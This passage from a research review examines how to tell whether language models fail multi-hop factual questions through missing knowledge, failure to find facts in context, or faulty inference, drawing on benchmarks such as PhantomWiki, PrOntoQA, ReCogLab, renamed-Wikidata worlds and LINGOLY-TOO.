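| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.8 → 93.7 | 48.0 → 49.2 | 94.0 → 98.7 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 26.8 → 91.6 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 85.0 → 87.0 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 32.6 → 34.0 | 29.3 → 27.1 | 40.4 → 40.2 |

Once GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3 8B had the facts, most of their errors on the Wikidata questions disappeared, so these models could evidently follow the chain. Supplying facts about how particular functions work hardly helped with programming, where a model can know what a function does and still be unable to write the program.

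If a model answers correctly once it is given the facts it seemed to lack, it may never have stored them, or it may have stored them and failed to recall them. The supplied facts are also a hint. If the question asks where the prime minister's spouse was born and the model doesn't know the birthplace, the list contains the final answer. A short list also shows the model which facts are relevant. Feng and colleagues tested whether this mattered by mixing in the facts that the model lacked for other questions. They used a stricter score, which also requires the written reasoning to contain every necessary fact. When the prompt contained the unknown facts for all 500 questions, Qwen-3 1.7B's score fell from 83.6% to 22.2%. GPT-4.1-mini's score stayed at 70.8%, so its success did not depend on having a short list of relevant facts.

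When supplying the facts doesn't help, the cause is also uncertain. Llama-3.2 11B barely improved on the Wikidata questions, possibly because the supplied facts contradicted what it had learned in training. A model trained when Rishi Sunak was Britain's prime minister may keep using Sunak after the prompt names Keir Starmer. That would be a failure to override an old fact rather than a failure to combine facts. Questions about invented people mostly avoid this conflict because the model has learned nothing about them beforehand.

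Correct answers can also mislead. Llama-3.2 11B answered 34.0% of the Wikidata questions correctly with the facts supplied, but its reasoning contained all the necessary facts in only 13.2% of cases. Feng and colleagues describe how a model asked for the birthplace of the current president's spouse can start from a former president and still answer correctly, because both presidents' spouses were born in the same place. The generator of an invented world can give the two spouses different birthplaces.

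Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, test whether a model that states one wrong fact makes further errors because it builds on the first. Three models answered 200 questions from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, many of them obscure. The researchers found 111 answers in which the model stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue from there.

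The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Two controls count against the explanation that the models had known the truth and an early slip had led them away from it. In the first, replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked about as well as replacing it with the correct one. On the 97 items where the model refused neither time, 39% of continuations contained a later error after the different wrong fact and 45% after the correct fact, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second, Sadi and colleagues asked for each fact on its own, and the models gave the right answer in only 2 of 111 cases.

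The first errors therefore came from facts that the models could not produce, though a test with the original passages, like the one in WikiProfile, might have shown that some of these facts were stored. It is less certain why any replacement helped. The new fact may have kept the models from adding details that fit the old one. Selection probably played a part too, because the researchers had picked answers that went wrong and then elaborated, so almost any new continuation might contain fewer errors than the originals.

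### What checking real facts cannot settle

A model can pass a probe by guessing. The opposite answers in TrapQA make it easy to estimate how often this happens, but most probes have no such check. Feng and colleagues ask ten times, but a model that habitually makes the same guess can still pass. A model can also make educated guesses about real facts. For example, someone with an Italian name was probably born in Italy. With invented facts, a model can still guess, but the experimenter can calculate how often it will be right. If a program assigns birthplaces at random from 50 invented towns, a guess is right 2% of the time, and the person's name doesn't help.

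A model may answer correctly because it memorised the combined answer during training. Yang and colleagues point out that testers cannot search for such answers in the training data of most widely used models, because developers do not release it. Searching public text is a partial substitute, but a sentence missing from a public collection may still be in a private one. Writing questions that seem unlikely to occur in ordinary text is a weaker safeguard, because it relies on the tester's judgement of what is unlikely. Invented facts remove this uncertainty if the experimenter keeps the combined answers out of the training text.

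A model can learn a shortcut even if no document states the combined answer. One document that mentions both *Imagine* and Yoko Ono may be enough, as with the celebrity questions discussed earlier. Yang and colleagues add that the relation alone can favour an answer if some answers often appear with it. With invented facts, the experimenter can avoid both shortcuts by putting each fact in a separate document and balancing how often each answer occurs. Inventing the facts is not enough by itself, because an invented biography that lists everything about a person in one paragraph still puts those facts in the same document.

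*Unknown training data.* A test can try to avoid answers the model may have seen in training by using events that happened after training ended. Yu and colleagues tested four models on 31 facts dated November 2024 or later. The models had stably answered 79% to 90% of the questions about older events, but they answered only 7% to 33% of the new ones, and no combined question passed the checks. Models can't combine facts they don't know, and any real fact a model knows without being told was in its training text or followed from it, so related facts and the combined answer may have been there too. Invented facts avoid this problem because the experimenter can teach them and keep a copy of every document that mentions them.

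Fictional knowledge bases also come with a complete answer key. TrapQA takes its scientists' details from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and a profile that lists no political office does not prove that the person never held one. All eight model settings got the same ten questions wrong, and some of those may be errors in the key. This concern mostly doesn't apply to the 424 Claude errors, because Claude's answers had matched the key on both probes. The key is less certain for everyday questions. One TrapQA item asks whether to tell a busy projection operator about a spare cable in person or over the show's chat. The key gives chat as the answer, but a sensible person could disagree.

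Other uncertainties remain whether the facts are real or invented. A model's recall of an invented fact can be as unstable as its recall of a real one, so the probes still need several wordings. Using invented facts also doesn't show whether a model that failed a combined question did so at recall or at inference. If Einstein and Witten were invented physicists whom Claude had learned about in training, its 424 errors would be just as hard to classify.

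## Invented worlds supplied in the prompt

When an experimenter writes invented facts into the prompt, the model has nothing to recall about the people in them, which removes the ambiguity in the Einstein and Witten test. The model can still overlook a sentence. To distinguish this oversight from faulty reasoning, the experimenter needs to control how much text the model must search and how many facts it must combine to answer each question. PhantomWiki, a program that Gong and colleagues released in early 2025, lets the experimenter control both.

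### How PhantomWiki builds a world

The program first builds families by picking a person, adding a parent or a child, and repeating until the world has the number of people the experimenter asked for. Then it adds friendships, with the same chance for every pair of people. Everyone gets a surname that follows the family tree, a date of birth that fits their relatives', a job from a list of more than 300 and a hobby from a list of more than 600.

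The program then writes an article of about 160 tokens on each person from templates, with sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching." Gong and colleagues first tried having Llama-3.3-70B write the articles, but it made factual errors, and an article that contradicts the answer key can make a correct answer look wrong. The articles list friends and immediate relatives but not cousins or nephews, so the reader has to work those out.

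The questions come from a grammar, a set of substitution rules. The simplest questions start as "Who is R?", where R stands for "the [relation] of" followed by either a name or another R. One substitution gives "Who is the friend of David?" and three give "Who is the nephew of the friend of the brother of David?" Other rules let the chain start from a job or hobby instead of a name, or end in a count or a date of birth. Gong and colleagues used 50 patterns, the longest chaining eight or nine relations, and drew ten questions from each.

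### One question worked through

To compute the answers, the program stores the world in Prolog, a programming language that holds facts and rules and searches for every way of satisfying a query. It builds the query alongside the English question. One of Gong and colleagues' examples is "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" Its query has three conditions:

```
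nephew(X2, Y), friend(X1, X2), hobby(X1, "birdwatching")
```

A separate rule defines nephews:

```
nephew(X, Y) :- sibling(X, A), son(A, Y)
```

That is, Y is X's nephew if X has a sibling A who has a son Y. Now suppose that in the world of Mira Quist, Ilse Corrow's hobby is birdwatching and her friend is Tam Brask, whose sister Wenna has a son, Joss. Working through the query from right to left gives:

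1. The person whose hobby is birdwatching is Ilse Corrow (X1).
2. Ilse Corrow's friend is Tam Brask (X2).
3. Tam Brask's sibling is Wenna (A).
4. Wenna's son is Joss (Y).

The question therefore takes four reasoning steps. "Nephew" accounts for two of them because the articles state only who is whose sibling and who is whose son. "Second cousin" would account for five.

Prolog returns every correct answer, and the model has to list them all. If Wenna had two sons and the model named only one, its precision would be 1 and its recall 1/2, for an F1 score of 2/3. (The score here compares lists of answers instead of words.)

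The step count doesn't include dead ends. One worked example in the prompts asks for the cousin of the person whose occupation is broadcast engineer. The engineer is Barabara Beltran, and four steps lead from her occupation through a parent and that parent's sibling to the cousin, Leslee Toombs. But Barabara has two parents, each with a sibling, and only one of those siblings has a child. A reader who checks both sides of the family has to read five articles.

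### Scores in early 2025

Gong and colleagues compared several ways of giving a model the articles:

- **Whole world, answer only.** The prompt contains every article and tells the model to give nothing but the answer.
- **Whole world, chain of thought.** The prompt contains every article and some worked examples of written reasoning.
- **One-off retrieval.** A search program picks the four articles most similar to the question, and the model sees only those.
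- **Step-by-step retrieval.** The model requests an article or searches for a word, reads the result and decides what to request next, for up to 50 rounds.

The table gives F1 scores for three of the four models. The one-off retrieval figures are from the version in which the models were asked for the answer only.

| People | Model | Whole world, answer only | Whole world, chain of thought | One-off retrieval | Step-by-step retrieval |
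|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | GPT-4o | 27.2 | 50.7 | 20.5 | 38.7 |
| 50 | Llama-3.3-70B | 25.6 | 48.4 | 17.6 | 35.8 |
| 50 | DeepSeek-R1-32B | 42.4 | 52.4 | 16.9 | 5.5 |
| 500 | GPT-4o | 16.8 | 41.0 | 13.6 | 37.4 |
| 500 | Llama-3.3-70B | 11.6 | 26.0 | 10.9 | 35.6 |
| 500 | DeepSeek-R1-32B | 18.3 | 19.7 | 12.1 | 3.6 |
| 5,000 | GPT-4o | too long | too long | 10.1 | 36.9 |
| 5,000 | Llama-3.3-70B | too long | too long | 7.6 | 30.9 |
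| 5,000 | DeepSeek-R1-32B | too long | too long | 8.3 | 4.7 |

Most figures are averages over three worlds, but most of GPT-4o's come from a single world because of the cost, so small differences between GPT-4o and the other models mean little. Gemini-1.5-Flash, the fourth model, mostly scored lower than GPT-4o and declined similarly.

When the invented world had 50 people, GPT-4o and Llama scored nearly twice as high if they could write out their steps, although the prompt contained the same articles. The worked examples probably helped as well, since they explain what an uncle and a cousin are. DeepSeek-R1-32B gained less from the change of prompt because it writes out its reasoning anyway. Gong and colleagues attribute its very low scores with step-by-step retrieval to its weakness at using search tools.

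One-off retrieval fails mainly because the search program doesn't give the model the facts it needs. If the question is who the nephew of David's friend is, the program can find David's article but not the friend's, because nothing in the question resembles it. By the definitions used here, these errors count as missing knowledge. Scores were close to zero on questions with five or more steps. With step-by-step retrieval, the model can read David's article first and then search for the friend's, and GPT-4o's score fell by less than two points as the world grew from 50 people to 5,000.

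All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since released far stronger ones. The PhantomWiki runs published in 2026 appear to cover only small models. In *PhantomEnvironments*, for example, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained and tested four models, the largest of which has 7 billion parameters. The table is therefore useful for understanding how the method works, but it is a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

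### Failing to find a fact in the prompt

A model can fail to find a fact in the prompt, either by overlooking it or by using another in its place, such as a different person's sister. This error resembles a recall failure, except that the fact is in the prompt instead of the weights. It differs from faulty inference in that a shorter or better-ordered prompt might fix it.

PhantomWiki separates trouble finding facts from trouble reasoning by changing one thing at a time. Adding people while keeping the same question patterns gives the model more text to search without lengthening the reasoning chains. Llama's score with chain of thought fell from 48.4 to 26.0 when the world grew from 50 people to 500, which suggests that it had trouble finding facts among the extra articles.

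A larger world also makes some questions harder. Half of the 50 patterns start from a job or hobby, and when more people share it, the model has more chains to follow and more answers to list. With 600 equally likely hobbies, a birdwatcher shares the hobby with an average of 0.08 other people in a world of 50, 0.8 in a world of 500 and 8 in a world of 5,000. But Llama's score barely changed (35.8 and 35.6) when it answered the same kinds of question with step-by-step retrieval. So most of the 22-point fall probably comes from having to read 500 articles at once, and little of it from the extra chains.

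The experimenter can also keep the world small and lengthen the chain. In worlds of 50 people, models that read the whole world or retrieved step by step scored nearly perfectly on the easiest questions. Scores fell steadily as the chain grew, and for models reading the whole world they approached zero at around 15 steps. This decline is weaker evidence of faulty inference than it looks. Small error rates add up over a long chain, as in the questions about historical dates, and each added step is another chance to fail at finding a fact or at using it.

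A one-step question helps because it requires finding a fact but not combining facts. *ReCogLab* (Liu, Prior and colleagues, 2025) introduced a generator that allows one-step and multi-step questions to be compared at many sizes. One of its tasks describes a network of friends and asks how two of them are connected. At distance 1, a single sentence contains the answer, and the models' performance hardly declined as the network grew. At greater distances, most models did well with 10 people, but in larger networks they were reliable only up to about six links. GPT-4o and Gemini Pro stayed reliable to that distance with as many as 70 people.

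Failure to find one isolated fact therefore can't explain most of the errors in these networks. The models struggled to find a series of facts among many similar ones, where each search depends on the result of the last. Liu and colleagues tested this by lengthening the prompt with more people and friendships, with irrelevant sentences about the people already there, or with lines from old novels. For the same number of tokens, extra friendships lowered scores by far the most. The novels lowered scores somewhat, and for some models the loss levelled off as more text was added. Length alone is a small part of the problem, at least for these models. Extra friendships add both candidates to confuse and paths to explore, so this experiment can't fully separate finding facts from reasoning either.

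Changing the order of the sentences in a prompt leaves the facts, the length and the required conclusion the same. Liu and colleagues tested this with chains of comparisons, such as which of several objects is heavier. Nearly every model did worse with the sentences in random order than with each comparison next to the one it links to. Even a fully reversed order gave better results than a random one. Order would make no difference to a model that could find every fact equally well, so at least the added errors come from how the models handle the text.

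Some models also answered a harder question better than an easier one. Liu and colleagues asked for either the number of links between two people or the exact path. Anyone who has the path can count its links, yet Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and a Mixtral model scored higher when asked for the path. Liu and colleagues suggest that asking for the path helps because it makes a model write more. If so, some of the wrong counts came from models that could have found the path but didn't because of how the question was worded.

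### Errors caused by the output cap

The test setup can also cause errors. Gong and colleagues cut off every output at 4,096 tokens, including those of DeepSeek-R1-32B. A model that is still reasoning at the limit never gives an answer, so it is marked wrong even if it has found every fact and drawn every conclusion correctly so far.

Invented content can make a model seem unable to reason when it has only run out of space to answer. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) tested models on chains of ordinary and invented logical operations. With a limit of 256 tokens, GPT-4o scored 98% on the ordinary "exclusive or" and 44% on an invented operation called ZENT. The model wrote longer answers for the unfamiliar rule and reached the limit before finishing. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it scored 100%.

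A limit of 4,096 tokens is more generous, but reasoning models use a lot of tokens. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4-reasoning wrote about 6,000 tokens per question on average, and a limit of 1,024 lowered its accuracy from 72% to 53%. Models not trained for reasoning were much less affected. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 93% of Qwen3-4B's outputs on mathematics and other reasoning tests and lowered its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%.

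To check whether the output limit is lowering the score, the tester counts how many outputs hit it and, if many did, raises it and runs the test again. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a model scored 52% with a limit of 256 tokens, which cut off 59% of its outputs. At 512 tokens, only 3% of outputs hit the limit and the score was 92%. Doubling the limit again added only about one point.

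Gong and colleagues don't report how many outputs they cut off. The limit probably matters little for GPT-4o and Llama, which had worked examples of a few sentences each to imitate, but it may have lowered DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores. That model's chain-of-thought score fell from 52.4 to 19.7 between 50 and 500 people, more than any other model's, and it may have needed more room to reason about ten times as many articles. Its scores are best read as lower bounds on its ability.

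### Grading each step

A wrong answer at the end of a long chain of reasoning does not show which step failed. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, found a way to check every step. Their dataset, PrOntoQA, consists of small hierarchies of made-up categories, with words like "wumpus" in place of "cat". Each question lists statements about the categories and asks whether a further statement is true. Every proof uses a single rule, applied up to five times: if everything that is f is also g, and a is f, then a is g.

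$$\forall x\,(f(x)\rightarrow g(x)),\; f(a)\;\vdash\; g(a)$$

A simple grammar produces the sentences, so a program can run it in reverse. It turns each sentence of the model's chain of thought back into logic and compares the result with the correct proof. Saparov and He illustrate the grading with real categories. Suppose Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, and no carnivore is herbivorous. The model has to show that Fae is not herbivorous, and has already written that Fae is a carnivore. Its next step could be:

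| Next step | Follows from the facts? | Leads to the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Fae is not herbivorous | Yes | Yes |
| Fae is a mammal | Yes | No (misleading) |
| Every carnivore is a cat | No (invalid) | No |

The program also records when a model skips a step, for example by going straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal". Saparov and He found that a strict score, which allows no skipped steps, underestimated the models. Scores that allowed valid shortcuts agreed much better with the share of correct final answers.

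Of the GPT-3 family models tested, only the largest version of InstructGPT did better than guessing. On five-step questions about made-up categories, 93.2% of its steps were valid under the one rule. When a proof failed, the model had usually first left the correct path by choosing a valid but misleading step, such as "Fae is a mammal". The longer it stayed off the path, the less likely it was to return.

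This fits the definition of faulty inference only loosely. The model has every fact and reasons correctly from the ones it picks, but it picks the wrong ones for the proof, so "failure of search" would describe it better. The order of the facts mattered here too. Accuracy fell to chance on five-step questions that listed the facts in the reverse of the order used in the proof.

*Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 500 of the hardest five-step questions. GPT-4o answered about 99% correctly and DeepSeek-R1 answered 100%. But when the researchers graded the steps of written solutions, every step was valid in only 7.6% of GPT-4o's solutions and 13.1% of DeepSeek-R1's.

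Those figures are compatible with the finding that single steps are sound, because Saparov and He counted valid steps, while Zhou and colleagues counted whole solutions, which fail if any step is invalid. If 93.2% of steps are valid, a ten-step solution has only about a 50% chance of containing no invalid step. If 77% are valid, the chance is about 7%. A model could therefore make mostly valid steps and still do as badly as GPT-4o did. The grader was another language model, GPT-4.1-mini. It agreed with human judgements on more than 98% of 200 steps, so its mistakes can't explain GPT-4o's low score unless it was much less accurate on the other steps.

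Graders of this kind are worse at detecting misleading steps. Zhou and colleagues count a step as relevant if a later step uses its conclusion. By that standard, "Fae is a mammal" is relevant once the model concludes from it that Fae is a vertebrate, even though both steps lead away from the goal. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models trained to grade reasoning, which often score correct but unnecessary steps highly. PrOntoQA avoids the problem because each question has one correct proof, which is available to the program.

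In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), including Saparov, returned to the problem of choosing steps. They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of moves ahead a reader must search to know which first step is right. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini handled much more lookahead than ordinary models, but their accuracy still collapsed. When they had to pick the next step of a proof written in English, the collapse began between 10 and 64 moves. With two possible next steps, their accuracy fell to about half, the same as guessing. The output cap didn't cause the collapse, because the reasoning models rarely reached it.

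Rameshkumar and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning on 20 hard problems where it had wrongly reported that no path existed between two points in a network. In 15 of the 20, it had overlooked a connection stated in the prompt. In one case, it considered whether point 860 led to point 227 and concluded that the list contained no such link, when it did. After the slip, its reasoning was consistent with its misreading of the list. The researchers conclude that the limit lies in reasoning, but this evidence points at least as much to failure to find facts.

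They also tested networks that were a single chain, where each point had only one possible next point, so the model only had to find each next link in a shuffled list. Accuracy still fell as the chain grew. When they listed the links in order, all the models were nearly perfect. The models could make the same inferences when they didn't have to search for each fact, which a limit on reasoning alone does not easily explain. InstructGPT in 2022 went wrong mainly by choosing a misleading step, while DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, on far longer problems, often went wrong by missing a fact.

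### A new world for every test

PhantomWiki and ReCogLab are generators instead of fixed sets of questions, so a tester can guard against contamination by making a new world for each test, after the model's training has ended. A world of 1,000 people takes PhantomWiki about three seconds, and the result is very unlikely to match any earlier world. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, each of which may or may not be friends, so the number of possible friendship networks is

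$$2^{1225}\approx 10^{369}$$

even before the program assigns any jobs or hobbies.

New worlds are useful only if scores on them are comparable. Liu and colleagues checked this by generating 30 versions of each of eight tests, with 200 questions per version, and running three models on all of them. Scores were similar across versions. Some variation is unavoidable, since a model that is right 70% of the time will typically score about three points above or below that on 200 questions by chance.

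A new world has different people but the same sentence patterns, relation types and question grammar. A developer can download the generator and train a model on any number of worlds. Kabra and colleagues openly trained their four small models on about 55,000 PhantomWiki questions, rewarding correct answers. They then tested the models in a new world of the same size, and the scores matched those from the training world at every level of difficulty. Scores were only slightly lower in a world ten times larger.

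Kabra and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned a general search skill instead of memorising facts. Their results rule out memorised facts as the explanation, and the models also improved on real-world questions. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) uses PhantomWiki as training data for the same purpose. But the result also means that testing on a new world cannot show whether a model was trained on questions from the same generator. If one model scores 60 and another 40, the first may reason better, or its developer may have included PhantomWiki questions in its training.

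Training can also teach a model shortcuts that work in every world the generator makes. In one version of the training, Kabra and colleagues added conditions to the questions, such as asking for a friend whose hobby is reading. The models learned to paste the whole question into the search tool, because an unusual hobby was enough to bring up the right article. They stopped breaking questions into steps, so they did worse on real questions. The same shortcut would work in a freshly generated world, because that world would have the same weakness.

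The surnames may offer another shortcut. They follow the family tree, so a model asked to name Dino Beltran's brother can narrow the choice to men called Beltran without reading Dino's article. This works in any PhantomWiki world. To detect such shortcuts, a tester has to change the wording of the articles, the naming scheme and the kinds of question, as well as the people.

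## Whether invented content is neutral

To blame a wrong answer on faulty inference, an experimenter has to assume that invented names don't make a task harder. Whether that is true depends on what the experimenter invents. The experiments use four kinds of material:

- plausible invented names, such as "Caleb Ardent" for a person and "Metrovale" for a city, which still show what kind of thing they name;
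- nonsense words, such as "wumpus", which show nothing;
- disguised real material, such as the news articles in which numbered markers replaced the names;
- familiar words in statements that contradict the real world, such as "all canines are cats".

Saparov and He built versions of PrOntoQA with true, false and made-up categories for this reason.

Meaningless labels can hurt a model's performance for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) describes a test in which ChatGPT reasoned about family trees whose relations had such labels. It did worse when the labels were random strings of four to eight letters than when they were symbols such as "r1". The two kinds of label are equally uninformative, but the model's tokeniser tends to split random strings into pieces, and the model often treated shorter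 strings as typing errors.

A disguise can also add a step to the reasoning. One puzzle in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) replaces the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 with Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. The two versions are logically equivalent, but the second requires the solver to decode the planets first. Disguises of this general sort lowered average performance by 41% to 49%. Because of the added step, such a drop doesn't show that the model relied on familiar wording.

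### Two worlds with the same structure

Gu and colleagues tried to change only the names in a connected network of facts from Wikidata, a public database. They had a language model rename every item that had a proper name. They gave the model each item's type and the new names of related items. If Vancouver became Metronis, then George Vancouver, after whom the city is named, became Altheon Metronis. The renaming rules were meant to prevent names like "Torioka" for Tokyo, which would still suggest Japan.

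They also moved every date forward by 39 years, so a presidency that began in January 2009 would begin in 2048. They left out measurements, because a height of 8,848 metres would identify Everest even if the mountain were renamed.

A language model first wrote the articles for the invented world. Because it saw only invented names, it couldn't recognise Austria, for example, and add a fact about Vienna. Another pass then put the real names back, which gave two sets of articles with the same sentences. Finally, the researchers told a model that each invented article described something real, asked it to guess what, and deleted every article it identified. This probably removed some of the best-known subjects, so a less filtered collection might favour real names more.

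Each world has 6,290 documents (6,920 in the paper's introduction) containing 161,000 facts. Gu and colleagues wrote 1,200 questions that combine two to four facts from different documents, such as what year Merith Watts founded the institution where Jorith Luque was educated. They also set 1,000 navigation tasks, in which a model starts on one page and must reach another by clicking links.

### The knowledge advantage gap

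If P_R is a model's score with real names and P_S its score on the same task with invented names, the knowledge advantage gap is

$$KA = P_R - P_S$$

Gu and colleagues measure the gap once when the model has only its stored knowledge (KA_base) and again when the model also has documents (KA_ext). The difference KA_base − KA_ext is positive if the documents narrow the gap.

The table gives F1 scores for two models. In the alternating condition, the model searches, writes one step of reasoning and searches again, for up to ten rounds. The last column shows the share of necessary documents that appeared in the top five search results, first for real names and then for invented ones.

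| Model | Condition | Real names | Invented names | Gap | Documents found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | One-off retrieval | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 56.1 / 45.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Alternating | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 58.9 / 52.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | All necessary documents | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | all |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | No documents | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 | – |
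| Gemini-2.0-Flash | One-off retrieval | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 56.1 / 45.1 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Alternating | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 | 60.6 / 57.5 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | All necessary documents | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 | all |

One-off retrieval raised every score but widened the models' disadvantage with invented names, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini. Alternating between retrieval and reasoning narrowed this gap by 5.2 and 10.3 points respectively, compared with no documents. When models received all the necessary documents, the gap disappeared or reversed, and the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b scored about 10 and 9 points higher with invented names.

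### Retrieval or inference

When the model had every document, invented names didn't lower its scores, so they probably don't make chains of facts harder to follow. Faulty inference is therefore a poor explanation for the 25-point gap under one-off retrieval, and the errors behind that gap come from missing facts.

The search program finds fewer of the necessary documents when the names are invented. It uses a language model to index the collection, and Gu and colleagues suggest that such programs may work less well on unfamiliar material. When the names are real, the model answering the question can also fill in a missing fact from memory. One question is whom Ryan Reynolds's city of birth is named after. If the search finds only the page on Reynolds, the model may still remember whom Vancouver is named after. In the invented version, Derek Veylan was born in Metronis, and the model has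 no memory of that city. This would explain why one-off retrieval widens the gap, since a model can make better use of an incomplete set of facts when it remembers the missing ones.

Gu and colleagues consider retrieval quality a main driver of the gap, but a rough calculation for GPT-5-mini suggests that memory may matter more. With invented names, the model scored 24.4 when the search found 45.0% of the documents. If the score rose in proportion, finding 56.1%, as the search did with real names, would raise it to about 30. The model scored 21.6 on the real-name questions from memory alone, and the same success rate on the remaining 70 points would add about 15. The total of 45 is close to the actual real-name score of 49.8. On these assumptions, better retrieval explains about 6 points of the gap and memory explains most of the rest.

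But the score may not rise in proportion to the documents found, because answering a question usually requires all its documents. In the tests with invented names, when GPT-5-mini switched to alternating retrieval, the share of documents it found rose by 7 points and its score rose by 14. At that rate, the 11-point difference in retrieval would correspond to about 21 points in score, though the switch also gave the model more chances to reason. The averages don't show which estimate is right, but an experimenter could find out by giving the model the same incomplete set of documents in both worlds.

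### Following links

The navigation tasks involve no search program, yet models still did better with real names. When GPT-5-mini saw only the links, it reached the target page 50.8% of the time with real names and 19.8% with invented ones. When it could also read the pages, its success rate barely changed with real names (52.3%) but rose to 30.6% with invented ones, so the gap fell from 31.0 points to 21.7. All six models tested still had gaps of 9 to 22 points when they could read the pages.

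Much of this gap is also ignorance rather than worse reasoning. Although the model reads the same sentences in both worlds, it has to choose a link before it sees the page behind it, and in the invented world it can't know where a city lies until it reads about it. In one real-world case, a model looking for the Brussels metropolitan area reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and would probably link to pages about Brussels, though no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. With links alone, GPT-5-mini used information from outside the visited pages in 48% of its steps, and Gemini in 60%. With the text available, the figures fell to 35% and 15%.

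### What the gap measures

A difference between two scores can combine several effects. Suppose M is the number of points a model gains from remembered facts about real names, C the number it loses because invented names are strange, and D the number it loses because memory interferes with what the documents state. Then

$$KA = M + C - D$$

Without documents, the model scores almost nothing in the invented world, so the gap is nearly all M. With every document supplied, GPT-5-mini's gap of −2.0 means only that D is two points larger than M and C together. Invented names might lower the score by a few points, with the loss hidden by interference with real names. For GPT-5-mini this loss can't be large, because it scored 90.1 with invented names and so lost at most 10 points to all causes. Gemini scored 80.3, so its hidden loss could be larger.

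Gu and colleagues attribute the reversed gap to distraction by stored knowledge. This is plausible, but the documents with real names state real facts, so a model's memory should usually agree with them. Distraction requires a mismatch, such as an outdated memory (a possible cause of Llama's trouble in TRACK) or a second employer that the document doesn't mention. Scoring could also contribute, because a model that answers "USA" may get no credit when the answer key has "United States of America". Invented countries avoid this problem because they have only the names in the documents.

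Swapping real names would help separate these effects. If the documents gave Toronto's facts to Lyon and Lyon's to Toronto, the names would be as familiar as before, but the model's memory would conflict with the text. The resulting drop in performance would give an estimate of how much this conflict interferes with the model's answers.

The result also comes from a particular kind of invention, in which names hint at what they refer to. A reader can still infer that the "University of Metrovale" is a university and probably in Metrovale. Gu and colleagues kept these hints deliberately, so their scores don't show how well models would perform if the university were called "xqvuto".

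### Disguising real languages

*LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and apply them to new examples. A model that can already translate into Welsh doesn't need to work out the rules of a Welsh problem, so the researchers removed the language names and respelled the words.

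Swapping letters at random could destroy the pattern the solver has to find. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is "-siz" after e or i and "-suz" after o or u. A swap that separated e from i would hide the rule. Khouja and colleagues wrote a set of permitted swaps by hand for each of the 82 problems and produced up to six disguised versions of each. Including the originals, this gave 6,995 small questions, and only exact answers counted as correct.

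The best score was about 0.59 on the original questions and 0.48 on the disguised versions, where GPT-5 scored highest. When only the worst version of each question counted, GPT-5 scored 0.29. That figure is harder to interpret, because the worst of several attempts will be lower than the average even if they differ only by chance.

Some of the models' success on the originals came from knowing the languages. When Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still scored 0.08 on the originals and 0.02 on the disguised versions. For example, it correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh. The disguise also lowered scores most on problems in widely spoken languages. Average scores fell by 0.59 for the Japanese and Finnish problems and 0.57 for the Italian one. Across the two hardest levels, the drop grew with the number of speakers.

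Memorised answers can't fully explain why models do worse on disguised problems. The researchers tested four models on five problems from 2025 that were not yet online, and all four did worse on the disguised versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.25 on the originals and 0.15 on the disguised versions. It could have used its knowledge of the languages to solve the originals, or the disguise could have made the problems harder.

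### Does the disguise add difficulty?

Khouja and colleagues tested this on 172 people who spoke only English. Half received an original problem and half a disguised one. The problems were all fairly easy, and most were in languages such as Warlpiri and Kabyle. The average score was 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the disguised versions. The participants knew almost nothing of these languages, so the disguise probably made the task harder for some reason other than removing useful knowledge. Those with disguised problems also spent somewhat less time on them, and Khouja and colleagues suggest that the strange spelling discouraged them. They accept that the models' lower scores on disguised problems should not be attributed entirely to earlier exposure to the languages.

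Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked the problems and confirmed that the same steps still solved them. One thought the new spelling made the problems slightly harder, and the other thought it made no difference. The spelling could still affect beginners.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. After allowing for differences between the problems, the estimated drop is 5.8 points with a standard error of 3.1, so the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 12 points. The best models' drop of 11 points falls inside that range.

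It is also unclear whether the models' scores fell more than people's on the same six problems. The paper's appendix reports that the models' average fell from 27.8% to 15.0%, a loss of 46% of the original score, compared with 26% for people. The main text instead reports that the models lost 8.6 points from a starting score of 45%, a loss of 19%, and that reasoning models had a smaller drop, about the same as people's.

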